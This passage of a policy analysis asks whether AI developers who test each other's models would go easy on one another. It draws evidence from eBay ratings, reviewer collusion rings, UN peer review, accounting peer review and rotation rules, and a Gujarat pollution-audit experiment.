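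A ring makes silence harder to keep up. Suppose A tests B, B tests C and C tests A, and a company starts publishing only once someone has published about it. A publishes a fault in B's model. B cannot answer with a report on A, but A will now keep publishing about B whatever B does, so B no longer benefits from staying silent. B publishes about C in the next round, and C publishes about A in the round after that. A's losses start two rounds after its first report, so A multiplies them by *d*², and silence holds only if *d*² is at least 0.4, which requires a *d* of at least about 0.63. In a ring of *n* companies, A's losses start after *n* − 1 rounds, so *d* to the power *n* − 1 must be at least *g*/*c*. For five companies, the threshold for *d* is about 0.80.

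This advantage disappears if all the other members start publishing as soon as anyone does. A's losses then begin in the next round, however long the ring is, and the threshold returns to 0.4. Members can only respond this way if they know who published first. Public reports show this, so they help outsiders judge an evaluator but also help the other companies punish a harsh one.

The calculation shows when silence can last, but companies may not settle into it. Publishing every time is just as stable, because if A expects B to always publish, A loses nothing by publishing too. The calculation also assumes that silence never resumes once a company has published. If both companies went back to silence after one round in which both published, A would gain 2 now and lose 3 once, and the threshold would rise to 2/3, or about 0.67. And if A gains more from publishing than it would lose from a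 harsh report by B, A will publish however patient it is, because the threshold would be above 1 and *d* can't be.

The biggest omission in the argument that reciprocal evaluators will go easy on each other is that other people can expose a fault. A government institute may find the same fault later, which would make a tester who stayed silent look incompetent or dishonest. Employees can leak, and some engineers will refuse to conceal a serious danger even if disclosing it hurts their employer. Testers also don't always find the faults in a system.

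### Fear of retaliation on eBay

The online marketplace eBay provides unusually good measurements of retaliation. Until spring 2007, the buyer and seller in each sale could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and eBay posted each rating immediately. In *Engineering Trust* (2012), the economists Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, who advised eBay on changing this system, analysed about 700,000 sales in seven countries. Buyers pay before sellers ship, so sellers have most of the opportunities to cheat, and a seller who has been paid rarely has much to complain about.

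Sellers complained anyway, usually after the buyer had. When both sides left a bad or withdrawn rating, the seller had gone second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who gave a negative rating after receiving one typically did so in less than a day. The two ratings were also much more closely correlated when the seller went second (0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). If each side had only been describing the sale, the order should have made little difference.

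In 2007 eBay supplemented its open ratings with detailed ones, which only buyers could give and which sellers saw only as averages. A buyer could now give a sale a low detailed score without the seller being able to retaliate for it. Among buyers who gave the lowest detailed score, those who also left a negative open rating received one in return 47% of the time, compared with 0.4% for those who left a positive open rating. About 15% of buyers who gave the lowest detailed score left a positive open rating, as did 30% of those who gave the next lowest.

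This comes close to a direct measurement of leniency, because the same person judged the same sale twice. Most angry buyers still complained publicly. But the figures leave out buyers who were too worried to leave any rating, and there may have been many. Two thirds of the eBay users who had received ratings had a perfect record, while an earlier study cited by Bolton and colleagues estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with about 21% of sales.

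Retaliation occurred in less than 1.2% of the sales in which both sides left a rating, partly because buyers took care not to provoke it. Similarly, if two AI developers test each other for years without a public quarrel, their reports may be fair, or each may have learned to leave out criticism that would provoke the other.

To find out whether the distortion did any harm, the economists had 192 students trade in a laboratory for 60 rounds. Sellers chose the quality of the goods after the buyer had committed to pay, and buyers could not cheat, so a seller's negative rating could only be retaliation. With open ratings, the market achieved 47% of the value that perfect trading would have produced. Adding a rating that only buyers gave raised the value achieved by 27%, because good sellers earned more from their reputations and had more reason to deliver. Hiding both ratings until each side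 had decided raised it by 16%, though that increase could have been due to chance.

Some of the evidence suggests a smaller effect. RentACoder, a site where people hired programmers, switched from open to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but the average rating hardly changed. Reciprocity had evidently made the two sides' ratings more correlated without raising them much overall. A later section covers Airbnb's randomised experiment on the same question.

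Most eBay buyers and sellers never dealt with each other again, so the threat of retaliation mainly worked within a single sale. A swap of AI evaluations has the same weakness when B reads A's report before finishing its own, even if the companies don't plan another swap.

### Agreements between reviewers

Evaluators can retaliate without any agreement, but sometimes they also agree to favour each other. Computer science conferences reject most of the papers they receive, and many of the people who submit papers also review them. *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (Littman, 2021) describes groups of researchers who arrange to review each other's papers and praise them. Members tell each other the titles of their papers, which defeats the rule that reviewers should not know who wrote a paper. They then volunteer to review those papers and hide their connections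 from the organisers.

*Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) analyses a form of collusion in which each reviewer handles a paper by the next, and the last handles a paper by the first. With three or more members this is a ring, and every paper in it is still likely to be accepted whatever its merit. Arranging evaluators in a ring therefore slows retaliation, but it doesn't prevent members from going easy on each other if they have agreed to do so.

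Nobody knows how common these groups are. Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘plot promotions using conference collusion rings’* (2021) reported that three conferences in 2019 had found evidence of them. After Littman's article appeared, other researchers told him they had seen the same thing elsewhere in computer science, and some alleged that it also happened in the review of American research grants. Littman mentions a case in computer architecture in which a junior researcher may have taken his own life rather than keep taking part in a possible ring, which suggests that some members may want to leave but feel unable to.

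Later research has mostly measured how hard it is to catch groups of colluding reviewers. Steven Jecmen and colleagues (2024) added simulated colluders to two realistic datasets of reviewers' requests for papers. In one, colluders who escaped detection still got assigned to review as many as 30% of each other's papers. When ten colluders asked for all of each other's papers, the best detection software identified a group that overlapped with the real one by only 31%.

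An agreement among five AI developers would be easier to watch for than one among ten reviewers in a pool of thousands, but it might also be easier to make. The colluding researchers competed mainly with people outside their group, whose papers lost the places that theirs took. Two leading developers could have a similar interest in being gentle with each other and strict with a smaller company, such as Cohere, that wanted to join them.

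### Friendship between governments

Evaluators may also be lenient because they value their relationship with those they evaluate, even without a threat or bargain. Governments review each other's human rights records in the United Nations' Universal Periodic Review, which covers every member state about once every four and a half years. Any member can make recommendations at a public meeting, and the government under review then says which ones it accepts.

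Terman and Voeten (2017), in *The relational politics of shame*, studied 41,066 of these recommendations. They scored each from 1, for praise or a trivial request, to 3, for a demand that the government change its behaviour. Governments were milder towards those that voted like them at the United Nations. The average score fell by 0.13 for each standard deviation of similarity in voting, and by about another 0.04 if the two were formal military allies. These effects are small, but individual reviews could be very gentle. At Tunisia's 2008 review, 64 governments spoke and more than 50 congratulated it on its record. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called the country a model of democracy. Less than three years later, mass protests against repression and corruption drove out its president.

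The study also tested for reciprocity and found none. Some governments reviewed others in the same year that they were reviewed themselves, when they had the most obvious reason to be polite. They were more likely to take part, but their recommendations were no milder than those of governments whose turn was further off. The difference was 0.01 on the three-point scale, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The United Nations drew lots to set the order of the reviews, so this comparison is close to an experiment, and it counts against the idea that reciprocal evaluators always go easy on each other.

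This evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Every government knew it would eventually be reviewed, so the study could only compare governments that expected a review soon with those that expected one later, not with governments that would never face one. The measure also treats all the other governments alike, though a Cuban diplomat presumably worried more about some reviewers than others. One diplomat told another researcher that many states used the process to "protect" and "support" each other.

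Friendly governments did sometimes criticise each other, and military allies made 1,454 recommendations of the most demanding type. After allowing for subject and severity, Terman and Voeten found that a government was about six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation if the reviewer's voting record was one standard deviation closer to its own. They argue that governments can dismiss criticism from an enemy as spite but have to take it seriously from a friend.

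The same reasoning can apply to an AI developer's report on a competitor. Readers learn little from a partner's praise, because the partner would probably have been polite anyway. If Microsoft reported a serious danger in an OpenAI model, readers would have good reason to believe it, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI could more easily dismiss criticism from xAI.

### What accounting firms reported about each other

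American accounting firms reviewed each other for about 25 years, and the results are public. The profession set up the system in the late 1970s, after a series of scandals, when Congress was considering creating a regulator. Firms that audited listed companies had to be reviewed every three years. They could choose their reviewers, and most chose another accounting firm. The reviewers interviewed staff and read a sample of audit files to judge whether the firm's quality controls worked, but they did not repeat the audits.

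Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, collected 1,001 of these reviews, nearly all from 2000 to 2003. In 914 of them, the whole review team came from one other accounting firm. The AICPA, the professional body that ran the reviews, banned reciprocal reviews because it feared collusion, and the researchers found no reciprocal reviews in their sample. Their evidence therefore shows how accountants reviewed competitors and colleagues when the reviewed firm could not review them in return.

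The reviewers seldom failed a firm. They gave 34 firms a "modified" opinion, for serious weaknesses, and 7 an "adverse" one, for very serious weaknesses. In one adverse case, they looked at six audits and found five of them substandard. The remaining 960 firms, or 96%, passed, but 507 of those had at least one significant weakness listed publicly in their report. After each review, the firm had to write to the AICPA about how it would fix any problems. Firms could also object if they thought the report unfair, but none did. This may be because the reports were accurate, or because the reviewers wrote down only what the firms were prepared to accept.

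Clients learned something new from the opinions. Firms with entirely clean reports gained an average of 3.5% more clients over the next year, while those with modified or adverse opinions lost 6.8%. Of the 41 firms in the second group, 12 had a net loss of clients and 2 had a net gain. Clients had not moved in this pattern the year before, and they responded to weaknesses they could not have seen for themselves. Firms with clean reports were also less likely to have clients that the SEC had disciplined for misleading accounts, although the SEC may have used the reports to decide whom to investigate.

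Other research is divided. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) describes a study of an insurer's private records that found that firms with bad reviews overworked their staff more and took on riskier clients. Another study it describes found no clear link between a firm's reviews and the quality of its clients' reported earnings.

On balance, the reviews were informative, but the reviewers may still have been lenient. A teacher who marks every pupil one grade too high still puts them in the right order, and a parent could use those grades to choose a tutor. People can't rely on a ranking in the same way to judge whether an AI model will help someone build a weapon, because even the safest of five models may be too dangerous to release.

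Some results suggest leniency. Teams the AICPA chose were harsher than other reviewers, but they did only 14 of the reviews. Firms were also harsher when they competed with the firm they were reviewing. Hilary and Lennox counted two firms as competitors if they had offices within 50 miles of each other or were both national firms. They conclude that reviewers who were not competitors may have been too kind. Alternatively, the competitors may have been too harsh, like the competing artists in the exhibition experiment. The data can't settle this, because nobody rechecked the audits.

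About a fifth of the firms also reviewed other firms, and these firms received better opinions in their own reviews, even after the researchers controlled for size and other characteristics. Good firms may have been more likely to take on the work. Reviewers may also have been gentler with firms that might one day review them or their friends. The ban on swaps did not rule this out, because it covered only the most direct form of reciprocity.

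### Changing reviewers after a bad report

Because firms chose their reviewers, they could also replace them. Lennox and Pittman looked at 907 pairs of consecutive reviews of the same firm. After a modified or adverse opinion, 18 of 26 firms (69%) changed reviewer, compared with 283 of 881 (32%) after a better one. The researchers also estimated which opinion each firm would have received if it had made the opposite choice about changing reviewer, and found weak evidence that firms' choices got them better opinions.

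Twenty-six firms is a small sample, and some of the reviewers may have been glad to leave. Still, a reviewer considering failing a firm had good reason to expect to lose the work. Paid third-party evaluators face the same pressure, which doesn't depend on reciprocity. Developers in a mutual evaluation could face both this pressure and the risk of retaliation. If OpenAI disliked Anthropic's report, it could write a harsh one in return and propose a swap with Google next time.

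After public inspections began and firms could more easily do without peer review, those that had received the worst review opinions were the most likely to stop taking part. A voluntary arrangement among AI developers would have the same problem, since the developer with the most dangerous model would have the most to gain by leaving.

### Deloitte's review of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. Enron had hidden its debts with false accounts, and went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. That same month Deloitte & Touche, another of the five, gave Andersen a clean review. In January 2002 Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing listed companies.

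The timing does not show that Deloitte was lenient, though it looked terrible. The AICPA did not let reviewers examine audits that were the subject of a lawsuit, and Enron's investors had begun suing in October, so Deloitte probably could not examine the Enron audit. Its staff could have followed every rule, reported honestly and still approved a firm that was about to collapse. Deloitte's reputation suffered anyway, along with that of the peer review system.

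Limits on what evaluators may test could cause a similar embarrassment in AI. Under the terms Anthropic and OpenAI discussed in 2026, neither would have tested the other's unreleased models. If an unreleased model had then caused a disaster, a recent clean report on its developer's older models would have looked like a favour to the developer, whatever the testers had really thought.

Accounting firms' peer reviews had lost the public's trust by 2002. That year the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the reviews, reported that many people summed them up as "You scratch my back, I'll scratch yours". A former head of the SEC told the Senate that the process was "too incestuous". The AICPA had banned pairs of firms from reviewing each other, and Hilary and Lennox found that firms had obeyed. But critics still saw a small group of large firms approving each other, so the ban had not been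 enough to make the reviewers look independent.

The supervising board depended on the AICPA for its funding, and the AICPA once withdrew the money during an argument about how much authority the board should have. An industry body for AI would face the same danger if its founders could stop funding it.

Hilary and Lennox left Andersen out of their sample because its review came out as the Enron scandal was unfolding. This was reasonable for a study of how clients respond to reviews, since Andersen's clients were leaving because of the scandal. But the best statistical evidence in favour of the reviews therefore excludes their most famous failure. Reviewers may have given useful warnings about hundreds of small firms and still have missed, or never looked at, the failure that did the most damage.

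### A public board takes over

Congress ended the system for auditors of listed companies with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board hires its own inspectors, with an average of 12 years' experience in accounting, who no longer belong to any firm. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory fee, and the SEC supervises it. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others every three years, and firms cannot choose their inspectors.

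Lennox and Pittman conclude that the new board used the accountants' old reviews of each other to decide which firms to inspect first. Of the firms it inspected in 2004, its first year of inspections, that had already been peer-reviewed, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion. The share fell to 3% in 2005 and zero in the next two years. A government institute could use AI developers' reports on each other in the same way, to decide which models need a closer look, without having to treat any of the reports as independent.

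The change made inspectors more independent, but the public learned less from them. By law, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm deals with them within a year, and its reports give no overall grade. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 of the reports and found no clear sign that clients responded to them. They also quote an accounting scholar who thought the board had traded expertise for "perceived independence". The board's reports listed an average of 1.3 faults, compared with 1.0 in the peer reviews, but the board and the peer reviewers counted faults so differently that this is weak evidence of which was stricter.

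The board had conflicts of interest too. In 2018 prosecutors charged former partners of the accounting firm KPMG and former employees of the board over a scheme to obtain secret lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. Some of the board's staff had left to work for KPMG, and others had hoped to. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty.

Accountants still review each other's audits of private companies. According to The CPA Journal's *Is Peer Review Having a Mid-Life Crisis* (2021), these audits make up most audit work. The United States has kept peer review for companies whose accounts matter mainly to their owners and lenders, but replaced it where millions of investors depend on the audit. A failure in one of the most capable AI models could affect far more people than a failed audit.

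### Which cases resemble AI developers

None of these groups is a close match for AI developers, and they differ in ways that affect how tempting silence is.

| Evaluators | How many | How often the same two meet | Are they rivals? | Are the reports public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Two to nine | Possibly with every new model | Yes | Yes, so far |
| eBay users before 2007 | 84 million | Rarely | No, they trade with each other | Yes |
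| Conference reviewers | Thousands | Often, within a small field | Yes, for limited places | Usually not |
| Governments | 193 | About every four and a half years | Some are, and others are allies | Yes |
| Small accounting firms | About 1,000 | Every three years, in one direction only | If they are neighbours | Yes |
| Largest accounting firms | Five | Every three years, in one direction only | Yes | Yes |

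The largest accounting firms are the closest comparison to AI developers. They were few, they competed for the same clients, and anyone could read what they wrote about each other. But there is little statistical evidence about them. Half of the firms in Hilary and Lennox's sample had 25 staff or fewer, only seven were national firms, and excluding those seven barely changed the results. The remaining evidence is mostly Deloitte's review of Andersen, and we can't tell from it whether Deloitte held anything back.

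AI developers would meet much more often than accountants did, and a company gives more weight to losses that come sooner. If it gives a weight of 0.7 to a loss three years away, and discounts at a steady rate, it gives a weight of about 0.97 to a loss three months away. That is far above the threshold for silence in the earlier example, even for a ring of five.

Rivalry makes evaluators less likely to go easy on each other, because they gain more from publishing a competitor's flaws. The accounting data suggest that competitors are harsher reviewers, and AI developers compete more fiercely than accountants in neighbouring towns. Staying silent about a flaw is also riskier for AI developers, because anyone with an account can test a released model and find what its official tester left out, whereas outsiders could not open an accounting firm's files. This protection is missing before release,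 when a rival might be one of the few outsiders with access.

Anthropic and OpenAI criticised each other freely in 2025, much as the calculation would predict. A harsh report could do little harm then, so *c* was low, and neither company had committed to another round, so *d* was probably low too. Regular tests of unreleased models, as Musk proposes, would raise both *c* and *d*, giving the companies much stronger reasons to keep quiet than they had in the 2025 swap, the only one whose results are public.

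## Does rotating or randomly assigning evaluators help?

Developers that test each other regularly have a reason to be lenient, because each expects to deal with the other again. One remedy is to keep changing who tests whom, either through random assignment or through rotation, which replaces the evaluator after a fixed time or number of rounds. American accountants have been subject to rotation rules since the 1970s, and economists have tried random assignment in a large experiment with pollution auditors in India. Both kinds of evidence are more relevant to evaluators who want to keep a client than to evaluators who fear a harsh report in return.

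### What rotation should cure and what it costs

Rotation is meant to reduce familiarity, one of the five threats in the accountants' code, and the influence of the auditor's wish to protect future fees. Under a rule that Italy enforced from the mid-1980s, a listed company hired an accounting firm for a three-year term and could renew it twice. A firm that annoyed its client could lose six more years of fees at the end of the first term and three at the end of the second. At the end of the third, it had no renewal to protect because the client had to change firms.

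Auditors may also work harder if a competitor will soon read their files. In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta quote a 2011 discussion paper from the American audit oversight board, which suggests that Arthur Andersen would have behaved very differently as Enron's auditor in 1996 if it had known that another firm was taking over in 1997.

The main drawback of rotation is lost knowledge. A new auditor has to learn how the company keeps its books and where mistakes tend to occur, and will probably miss some while learning. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, adds that auditors who must leave soon have less reason to acquire that knowledge. AI evaluators have a similar problem. In the 2025 swap, Anthropic ran most of its tests through a set-up that did not suit OpenAI's models, and a team testing those models a second time would be less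 likely to do that.

Accountants distinguish between replacing the partner (the senior accountant in charge of an audit) and replacing the whole firm. Similarly, an AI developer could change the engineer who leads its tests of a rival's model, or a central body could assign a different developer to run them. A new lead engineer may solve the problem of familiarity but not that of reciprocity, because the engineer works for the same developer, which is still waiting for the rival's report on its own model.

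### American and European rules

American law requires accounting firms to rotate the partners who lead and review a listed company's audit. Section 203 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Appendix V*, forbids a firm to audit a listed company if the lead or reviewing partner has worked on that company's audit in each of the previous five years. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, which implemented the section, limits partners to five or seven years depending on their role and then requires lead and reviewing partners to stay away for five years. Before the Act, the profession's own limit was seven years, followed by a two-year break.

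Congress did not require a change of firm, which Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) attributes to heavy lobbying by the accounting industry. According to *Audit rotation misinformation*, the congressional watchdog then called the General Accounting Office concluded in November 2003 that firm rotation might not be the most efficient way to improve audits, given the institutional knowledge that would be lost. The oversight board reopened the question in 2011 and held hearings in 2012 but never adopted a rule. Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama, told Treasury & Risk that there was little to gain from going beyond partner rotation.

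The European Union went further in its *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014). Article 17, as reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, limits an audit firm to ten years with any "public-interest entity", a category that covers listed companies, banks and insurers. The firm must then stay away for four years. Under guidelines from the CEAOB, the committee of European audit regulators, if the firm comes back sooner, its earlier years still count towards the ten. Countries can allow longer terms on certain conditions. The UK Government's *The Statutory Auditors and Third Country Auditors Regulations 2016* (2016), for instance, let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company reappoints it after a formal selection procedure.

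None of these periods would suit AI developers. ChatGPT is only four years old, so a rule that allowed ten years with one evaluator would not yet have required anyone to switch evaluators.

### Evidence on replacing the partner

Researchers usually see only a company's finished accounts, and have to guess how many errors the auditor caught. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used Chinese data showing the adjustments that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Audits were better just before and after a compulsory change of partner, with auditors requiring more corrections in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first.

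The increase in corrections in the auditor's last year fits the idea that people check more carefully when a successor is about to see their work. A new auditor's perspective can't explain it, since the same person was still in charge. The companies could also have made more mistakes that year, but it is hard to see why they would make more just before their auditor left.

Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu (2014), in *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality*, studied 273 listed Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011. Audit quality improved in the three years after a compulsory change of partner, most of all in provinces with many competing audit firms and weak legal institutions. It did not improve where a few large firms dominated the market. That is discouraging for AI, which also has only a few leading developers, but the reason may not apply to AI. Large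 accounting firms may already have had better internal checks, leaving less for rotation to improve.

The largest American study of audit partner rotation found little effect on audit quality. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the oversight board on 3,333 clients of the six largest audit firms from 2008 to 2014. The data covered 3,852 partner changes, 62% of them compulsory. They found no decline in quality over a partner's five years on any of many measures, including unusual accounting entries, corrections to published accounts and faults found by the board's inspectors. Their tests could detect quite small changes.

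New partners worked more hours in their first year, while clients paid lower fees. For large and complicated clients, the extra work came before the handover, when the new partner followed the old one. The published version, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), calls this "shadowing". The only sign of a fresh look was that companies announced more corrections to earlier accounts in the two years after a change of partner, which may mean that some new partners found errors their predecessors had missed.

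These results do not show that rotation is useless, because every partner in the sample had to leave after five years and the study could not test what would have happened to audits if partners had stayed much longer. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline. They also found that companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts in the year before an unplanned change of partner. This suggests that firms sometimes remove a partner whose work is poor, and a fixed timetable is no substitute for doing so.

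In China, an audit partner can return to a former client after two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* reports that partners who did return treated those clients more favourably, expressing formal reservations about their accounts less often. Partners who expect to return still have a relationship to protect. In a pool of five AI developers, every evaluator would return to the same developer fairly soon.

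### Evidence on replacing the firm

Italy's long experience with audit firm rotation makes it the best place to study the practice. Cameran and colleagues (2016) examined 1,184 yearly sets of accounts from 171 listed Italian companies between 1985 and 2004 to see whether auditors became stricter in their third term, after which they could not be renewed.

Their main measure was "abnormal working capital accruals". Working capital means short-term assets such as stock and unpaid invoices, minus short-term bills, excluding cash and loans. It usually grows in line with sales. If a company's sales rise from €100 million to €110 million, for example, working capital of €20 million should rise to about €22 million. If the accounts show €25 million, the extra €3 million (about 2.7% of sales) is abnormal. The company may have good reasons for it, or it may be counting invoices that customers will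 never pay. A strict auditor would push the figure down.

The figure was on average 1.2% of sales lower in the third term than in the first, after the researchers adjusted for company size, growth, debt and other differences. Investors also seemed to trust the reported profits more in the third term. This supports the theory that auditors are stricter when their contract can't be renewed. But strict accounts can still be inaccurate, because a company can also understate its profits.

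Other researchers studying Italy interpreted a similar pattern in the opposite way. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio found that the quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change of audit firm than later. New firms also charged less at first, but more than recovered the discount through later fees. The researchers concluded that the Italian evidence did not support compulsory rotation. An earlier paper by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, *Auditor tenure and auditor change* (2009), found that compulsory changes tended to harm audits, while voluntary changes tended to improve them.

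All three studies found that Italian audits got better the longer a firm stayed. Auditors may have become stricter as they had fewer renewals left to protect, or they may simply have got to know the client. If learning were the only cause, much of the improvement should have come by the second term. In a simple comparison of averages, the 2016 study found no significant difference between the first and second terms, which favours the renewal explanation. But the same study reports that 58% of the disciplinary measures against Italian audit partners concerned auditors in their first three years with a client. Only 39% of the accounts in its own sample came from those years, so new auditors probably made more mistakes, and both explanations may be partly right.

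If so, a tester that serves for only one round has no renewal to protect, like an audit firm in its last term, but it doesn't know the model, like a firm in its first. Italy has avoided some of this problem since 2006 by having audit firms serve a single nine-year term that the client cannot end at the three-year mark. This gives them time to learn, and they don't have to please anyone to stay.

Direct evidence on the European rule has come more slowly. The rule has applied since June 2016, but transitional arrangements let many long-serving firms stay until 2020 or 2023. Research on rotation in general is plentiful, and *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 empirical studies. Most of the studies described here lack an independent measurement of the truth.

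### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) had such a measurement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute must hire private auditors to measure what they release into the air and water. The auditors visit three times a year and send the results to the state regulator. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose its auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A full set of measurements at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees, which means many auditors probably skipped some.

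Soon after the auditors' visits, the researchers sent engineers to repeat the measurements at some of these factories. The auditors had reported soot and dust above the legal limit at 7% of factories, while the engineers found it at 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' soot and dust figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

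Gujarat already had a rotation rule that barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the factory still chose the next firm, so a firm had good reason to build a reputation for leniency even if it was about to lose that client.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half stayed in the ordinary system, and the rest got a package of reforms.

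| Reform | Problem it addressed | Evidence of its separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors at random | Factories shopped for lenient auditors | None |
| A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees | Auditors depended on the factory, and fees did not cover the work | None |
| Engineers re-checked a random fifth of readings | Auditors could invent figures safely | Weak |
| Auditors earned more for accuracy, in the second year only | Auditors could take the fee and skip the work | Moderate |

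Together, the reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a reading falsely and removed roughly 70% of the average understatement of pollution. The factories also cut their pollution, mostly the dirtiest ones, which faced the harshest penalties. Some audit firms worked in both halves of the experiment at once, and they reported more honestly where the reforms applied. Better incentives had changed their behaviour, so the improvement did not depend on finding better auditors.

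The first three reforms were introduced together, so nobody knows how much random assignment achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. A factory can still bribe an auditor it did not choose if nobody checks the figures, and checks help less if the factory can hire a more lenient auditor the next year.

There is some separate evidence on the bonuses. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been falling but jumped just as the bonuses began. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have contributed. The evidence on re-checks is thinner. Auditors working in the ordinary system reported more accurately if engineers had recently re-checked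 one of their other factories, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

The experiment leaves out the main difficulty of mutual evaluation, because no factory audited its own auditor. It shows that a central body can stop evaluators from trying to please the companies that hire them, but not that the same reforms would stop evaluators from fearing retaliation. Money would also matter less to AI developers. Google would not change its report on Claude for a bonus, though it might care if the central body published each tester's accuracy.

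Re-checks would be useful for AI evaluations but harder to carry out than in Gujarat, where auditors had to measure a fixed list of pollutants at fixed places and engineers could repeat the same measurements. An AI evaluator can be lenient by never trying the attack that would have worked, and repeating the tests it did run would not reveal this. A second team would also have to search for attacks itself. Another approach, from a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite, is for the person in charge to secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. A central body could have a developer train a known fault into one copy of a model, then see which testers find it and which of those report it.

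The study's caveats also apply to AI. It lasted only two years, and the engineers who did the re-checking might eventually have colluded with the auditors. The study also suggests that assignments should last more than a year when an evaluator needs a long time to learn about a client.

### A timetable for five developers

A central body could rotate evaluators while barring any two developers from testing each other in the same round. Suppose five developers are arranged in a circle. In round 1, each tests the developer one place along, in round 2 the developer two places along, and so on.

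| Round | A tests | B tests | C tests | D tests | E tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D | E | A |
| 2 | C | D | E | A | B |
| 3 | D | E | A | B | C |
| 4 | E | A | B | C | D |

After four rounds, every developer has tested every other one exactly once, and no two have tested each other in the same round. But the rotation only delays reciprocity. A tests B in round 1, and B tests A in round 4. C waits only one round, because A tests C in round 2 and C tests A in round 3. If the body ran round 4 before round 3 and then repeated the cycle, every developer would wait exactly two rounds for its chance to retaliate.

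A delay of two rounds is a weak protection if rounds are frequent. With a round every three months, a company that discounts a loss three months away by 3% would discount a loss six months away by only about 6%. In the earlier model of retaliation, that would hardly weaken the incentive to stay silent.

The body could remove direct reciprocity altogether by repeating rounds 1 and 2 and never holding rounds 3 and 4. A would always test B and C, while D and E would always test A. One company in every pair would still test the other, but the roles would never reverse. B could punish A only by persuading D or E to do it. The drawback is that each developer would face the same two testers every six months, indefinitely. The testers would get to know its models well, but they might also become too close to its staff.

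With six developers, round 3 creates a new problem. Each company tests the one three places along, so A and D test each other, as do B and E, and C and F. The body could skip that round, but then those pairs would never test each other. It could also have A, B and C test first, but D, E and F would then write their reports knowing what A, B and C had said about them.

Drawing lots does not prevent swaps either. With one test per developer, as in the smaller pools described earlier, there are 44 possible arrangements for five developers, and 20 of them (45%) contain at least one swap. For six developers, 105 of 265 arrangements (40%) do. Adding more developers barely lowers the chance of a swap somewhere in the pool, which levels off at about 39%. The chance that a particular developer is in a swap does fall, from 18% in a pool of five to about 11% in a pool of nine.

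The body could redraw whenever a swap came up. For five developers that leaves 24 arrangements, all of them rings. A would then have a one in four chance of being assigned to test B each round, and over many rounds B would test A just as often as under the fixed timetable. The lottery's advantage is that A and B could not agree to trade mild reports next quarter, because neither would know when it would be testing the other.

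### How far a small pool can stretch

Rotation requires enough eligible evaluators. If each evaluator serves for one year and then stays away for four, the gap required of European audit firms, every developer needs five. AI has few candidates, and Microsoft could hardly evaluate OpenAI because it owns a stake in the company. Musk's plan avoids this shortage by having every developer test all the others, but that leaves no other evaluators to rotate in.

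When only two companies evaluate each other, they can rotate only the staff who do the evaluations. Evidence from American audits suggests that doing so in the first few years would help little, since audits did not get noticeably worse while the same partner stayed in charge.

Rotation also creates a problem in AI that accounting mostly avoids, because an accounting firm doesn't make the same products as the manufacturer it audits. Each time an AI developer gets a new tester, another competitor sees how its model behaves and where it fails, and after four rounds of the timetable every rival has seen this. A proper handover would make the problem worse. Shadowing helps a new audit partner learn quickly, but if C took over the testing of B's model from A, C would learn from A's notes about weaknesses that B might not have fixed.

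Third-party evaluators and government institutes could ease both problems. They have no competing models, so B loses less by letting them read a rival's notes. Suppose A tests B's model in one round and METR tests it in the next, first repeating some of A's tests, then trying the attacks A left out. The pool of evaluators would need fewer rivals, and A would write its report knowing that METR would soon check it. China's audit partners seem to have worked harder when they knew their work would soon be checked. However, METR would need enough access and computing power to check A's work properly.

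## Do blinding and disclosure help?

Unlike rotation, which changes who writes the report, blinding keeps the same people but limits what they know. In a mutual evaluation, it could hide who made the model, who is testing it, or what the other side has found. Disclosure gives readers facts about the evaluator so that they can decide how far to trust it.

The other side's findings are the easiest of these to hide, and a large experiment has measured what happens when a company hides them.

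### Airbnb's experiment

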